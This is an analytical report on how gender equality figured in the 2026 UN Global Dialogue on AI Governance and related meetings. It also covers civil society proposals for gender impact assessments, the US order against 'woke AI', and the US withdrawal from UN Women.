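At the opening session, General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock gave her figures on sexual deepfakes of women and girls. UN Secretary-General António Guterres focused on children and said any future agreement must protect them from manipulation and abuse, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* reported that Kalliopi Mingeirou of UN Women also warned about sexual deepfakes.

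Gender had a smaller place in the opening of the session on AI's social and economic effects. According to a machine-made transcript, United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, the session's co-chair, who is the co-founder of the software company Yellow.ai, proposed to examine AI through five "lenses": social, economic, cultural and linguistic, technical, and environmental. The session's official title mentioned neither gender nor the environment. The co-chair included the environment just after an official of the UN's environment programme pointed out its omission. None of the opening speakers pointed out the omission of gender, though the session was due to last three hours and others could have raised it later.

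The fullest discussion took place outside the main programme. Globethics' *Gendering AI* (2026) announced a 45-minute midday side event on 7 July to define specific ways of dealing with algorithmic bias. The listed speakers included UNESCO's head of bioethics and the director of AI at Shutterstock, a stock image company. Geneva Graduate Institute's *The design of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that panellists at a side event on the same subject noticed that most of the audience were women who already agreed with them.

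Governments were also divided on human rights, the basis of UN Women's demand. The Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. Neither did Türkiye or Japan, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to AI "grounded in international human rights law". Leaving the phrase out of a short speech suggests that a government was more interested in discussing other topics, but it does not prove opposition. Japan, for example, has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

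The analysis identified universal access to AI as the theme most likely to produce commitments. That gives UN Women an opportunity, because women in poorer countries are less likely than men to use the internet on a phone. A government that wants more of its people to use AI has a reason to measure women's access separately, even if it has little interest in gender bias in chatbots' answers.

### What reached the official documents?

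The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue and published a non-binding summary. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw emerging agreement that AI holds great promise, which must be weighed against its risks, and that countries remain far apart in infrastructure, skills and computing power. They also saw emerging agreement that everyone must consider human rights, "and in particular protecting children from AI-related harms", throughout the AI lifecycle, and that no government or company can govern AI alone.

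The third area covers part of what UN Women wanted, since women's rights are human rights, and the reference to the lifecycle is close to UN Women's own wording. In practice, though, a government can promise to respect human rights without checking how any system treats women, whereas if it promises to protect children, it has to show some measure for them.

The UN's scientific panel gave women more attention. Its 40 independent experts published their *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) a week before the Dialogue. They wrote in the executive summary that sexual deepfakes disproportionately harm women and children. Later in the report, they noted that such abuse can discourage women from taking part in public life, especially when it targets journalists, and listed women among the groups that biased AI often harms.

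However, the panel's chapter on the economy does not distinguish women's jobs from men's. It discusses falling employment among young American workers and Danish data that show no such effect, but not UN Women's claim that the disruption will affect women most. The experts criticised the evidence for concentrating on rich countries, large firms and formal work. Many women in poorer countries work informally, so separate results for women and men would be useful in the panel's later reports.

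The panel could not have endorsed UN Women's demand, because its mandate is to assess evidence, not to recommend policies. But it does describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. This helps UN Women's argument, because testing systems before release is one way to get evidence earlier.

### The AI for Good Summit and the companies

At the AI for Good Summit, the discussion moved from abuse and rights to business and careers. EQUALS held two sessions there, which its *Building an Inclusive AI Future* describes. EQUALS is a partnership for women in technology whose founders include the UN's telecommunications agency and the mobile industry body GSMA.

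In the first session, Jayathma Wickramanayake of UN Women and a representative of the United Arab Emirates' General Women's Union discussed what success for women entrepreneurs should look like by 2030. Other speakers, including one from the accounting firm EY, described how women already use AI to find customers and run their businesses. They named lack of finance, training and business contacts as obstacles. In the second session, speakers from the OECD and LinkedIn discussed women's jobs. Participants argued that training would not be enough without changes to recruitment, promotion and workplace culture.

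EQUALS listed the sessions' common themes, but no commitment by an AI developer. Neither session was mainly about how AI models treat women. Skills and entrepreneurship are easier subjects for a technology company, because more women using AI means more customers, while publishing a model's errors could embarrass the company.

UN Women's text did not specify a test, so a company can welcome the call without changing a product. A developer could answer it by publishing, with each new model, how the model treats women and men in common tasks. OpenAI did something similar in October 2024, 20 months before the call, when it tested whether ChatGPT answered the same request differently for users with different names. It concluded that fewer than 1 per cent of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype, though it used another AI model for much of the judging.

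### UN Women's new Hub

In September 2026, UN Women launched a Digital, Innovation and AI Hub to bring together governments, technology companies, researchers, AI experts and women's rights organisations, according to Down To Earth's *UN Women launches AI hub to put gender equality at centre*. The hub is meant to counter gender bias and online violence, make AI systems reflect women's lives, and get gender-responsive policies adopted for new technologies.

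The launch coincided with the annual gathering of world leaders at the UN General Assembly in New York. UN Women complained that women and girls were still largely absent from the AI debates there, which suggests it was not satisfied with the results in Geneva.

For the launch, UN Women said that men hold nearly eight in ten AI jobs. That leaves women with a little over 20 per cent, compared with the 30 per cent in its text three months earlier. A fall that large in one summer is implausible, so the two figures probably come from different definitions or different years. UN Women would be more convincing if it used one series consistently.

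The Hub could assign specific tasks to specific organisations, which the June text did not do. Its usefulness will depend on its budget and on what companies agree to share with it. It would fill a gap if it could test models before release or publish companies' own results for women and men. If it only held more meetings, it would add little to those that EQUALS and others already hold.

### Feminist critics

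The strongest feminist criticism concerned how the Dialogue discussed women. The Geneva Graduate Institute published a commentary on 28 August arguing that speakers on the main stage discussed gender mostly through statistics, above all Baerbock's figures on deepfakes. Such numbers show that a problem exists but not what causes it, and officials may choose a remedy because its results are easy to count. The commentary gave the example of a project in Bangladesh that lent poor women mobile phones so that they could reach the market. The organisers could count the phones, but the project did not change the causes of the women's poverty.

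It proposed meetings in which people who disagree start from the points they share. It also suggested smaller improvements, such as gathering feedback digitally and discussing it while people are still in the room. At one plenary, the organisers had left sticky notes on the chairs for feedback and collected them at the exit.

Supporters of statistics can reply that numbers often prompt companies to act. Facial analysis software, for example, improved within months of researchers publishing its error rates for darker-skinned women. The commentary did not reject numbers altogether, but called for reading them in context. The deepfake figures, for instance, come from counts of videos from 2019 and 2023, and don't show whether to act against the app, the website or the person who made the image.

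Civil society groups also made demands. AUDRi's *Centering gender equality in AI* (2026) came out on 19 June, three days before UN Women's text. On the first day of the Dialogue, two media organisations and a UNESCO university network published WACC's *Women’s Human Rights, Gender Equality and AI*. On 31 July, five coalitions published Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), in which they complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too little representation at the Dialogue. The June and July documents are not independent, because AUDRi belongs to the Gender in Digital Coalition, whose civil society members helped to write the July report.

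| Source | Checks on AI systems | Bans or pauses | Role of affected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUDRi | Mandatory gender impact assessments before and after release | Consider pausing high-risk systems that lack safeguards | Speaking rights in plenaries and a review of documents before publication |
| WACC and partners | Transparency rules, with methods such as outside audits | None proposed | Help for women's organisations to use AI tools |
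| Five coalitions | Mandatory gender impact assessments before release, and minimum performance for different groups in medicine, courts and social protection | Ban or pause uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights | Direct funding to take part in oversight |

The coalitions' minimum performance standard is the most specific of these ideas. In a made-up example, a country requires diagnostic software to find at least 90 per cent of cases in each sex. Software that finds 95 per cent of cases in men and 85 per cent in women would fail, even if it averaged 90 per cent overall. The developer would have to improve the software's results for women before selling it. Setting the threshold too high could keep out software that is better than the doctors it assists.

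A mandatory impact assessment is easier to write into law but may change less, as Amsterdam's pilot showed. AUDRi's version is better because it requires a second assessment after release. The coalitions also warned that internet access alone would not solve the shortage of data about women. The 2.2 billion people offline are largely missing from AI training data, and the gap may become permanent as new models train on the output of older ones.

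### The American order against "woke AI"

Opponents of such demands think developers already do too much to correct their models. Their position became American policy on 23 July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to large language models that federal agencies buy and sets two principles for them:

- truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty;
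- ideological neutrality: developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

The order's main example of an ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). It defines DEI in AI to include suppressing facts about race or sex, manipulating how a model represents either, discriminating on the basis of race or sex, and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages linked to traits such as sex and race combine.

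In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. New contracts for language models must require suppliers to follow the two principles. If a supplier breaks them and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system. Suppliers can show compliance mainly by providing documents, such as a description of the model and rules for its use, and a way for users to report bad answers. There is no test with a pass mark, so much depends on how each agency words and enforces its contracts, which outsiders can rarely see.

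Developers began to publish more about political bias after the order. OpenAI released a test of its models in October 2025, and Anthropic released one in November. Anthropic used a paired test, with politics in place of gender. It gave its model requests on the same political topic from opposing sides and compared the answers. The order may not have been the reason for these releases, since users had complained about political bias for years. But the releases show that developers can test for a sensitive kind of bias and publish the results when they want to.

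### Do such demands push ideology into models?

The best argument for the order is that a few companies decide how models used by more than a billion people describe women and men. A developer that trains a model to show a higher share of women among engineers than there is in reality is making a political choice for people who never voted on it and may not notice it. Google's AI-generated pictures of Black Nazi soldiers showed that such corrections can also make a model less accurate. Opponents of UN Women's call could add that most of the newer models in the hiring tests already favour women slightly, so further pressure that way might increase discrimination against men.

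UN Women's supporters can answer that leaving a model alone is not neutral either, because the model keeps the stereotypes in its training text. The order forbids only ideological judgements that developers build in deliberately, so a model that picked up a bias from old texts may still satisfy the neutrality principle, even though the order also names sex discrimination as a problem. The government is also making a political choice by naming DEI as a dogma but no conservative equivalent. Company lawyers may advise against any work on gender that an official could call DEI.

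The order conflicts with only some of what UN Women wants. Software that misses fewer illnesses in women is more accurate, which fits the truth-seeking principle. Giving a man and a woman with identical CVs the same answer and the same suggested salary is equal treatment. The conflict is mainly over portrayal. Telling a model to show equal numbers of female and male judges, whatever the real proportions, could count as manipulating how it represents sex. A developer could avoid most of the problem by having the model follow requests that specify gender and by explaining openly how it handles requests that don't.

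### The United States leaves UN Women

On 7 January 2026, Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 international organisations, including UN Women and the UN Population Fund. The memorandum described them as contrary to American interests. UN Women is part of the UN and has no separate membership that a state can cancel, so the memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation and funding as far as the law allows. The United States can still speak and vote in the General Assembly, which oversees UN Women.

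The direct financial loss is fairly small. UN Women depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions, and its annual income in the early 2020s was more than $500 million. Congress usually set aside about $10 million a year for it in that period:

10 ÷ 500 = 2%

American grants for individual projects were in addition to that. The loss still matters to an organisation that may have to merge with the Population Fund to save money, but any cuts by larger European donors would hurt it more.

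The political loss is probably greater. Many of the most widely used models come from American companies, and UN Women can now expect little help from their government. At the end of December 2026, the United States is also due to leave UNESCO, which wrote the most detailed international text on gender and AI. UN Women can still approach the companies directly or work through governments that regulate them, such as those in the EU.

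### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Tests can settle some of these disagreements, which are factual, such as whether a model recommends lower pay to women or whether a correction makes the model less accurate. A supporter of the American order and a feminist critic could agree on the prompts in advance, run the test together and accept the result.

Other disputes would remain even with perfect data. People would still disagree about whether a model's stories and pictures should match the real workforce, as with the image search for "CEO", because they have different views of what stories and pictures are for. They would also disagree about whether equality means equal selection rates or equal true positive rates.

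They also disagree about who should decide. AUDRi wants women's groups to help make decisions, not just give their opinion. The US government told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Many developing countries object that they have little say over systems built elsewhere, and they may see a rule written in Washington as no more legitimate than one written by a company. UN Women took no position in its text on who should decide.

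Keeping the two kinds of dispute separate would help. Governments that can't agree on how a chatbot should portray women might still agree to publish medical software's error rates for women and for men. They could leave portrayal to national law or to users.

### The next meeting

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. New co-chairs were already planning it in November, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The five coalitions have asked for regional and online consultations beforehand, plenary speaking places for women's organisations, and help with visas, especially for people from poorer countries. Visa problems kept some people away from Geneva, and participants from abroad will need permission to enter the United States for the New York meeting.
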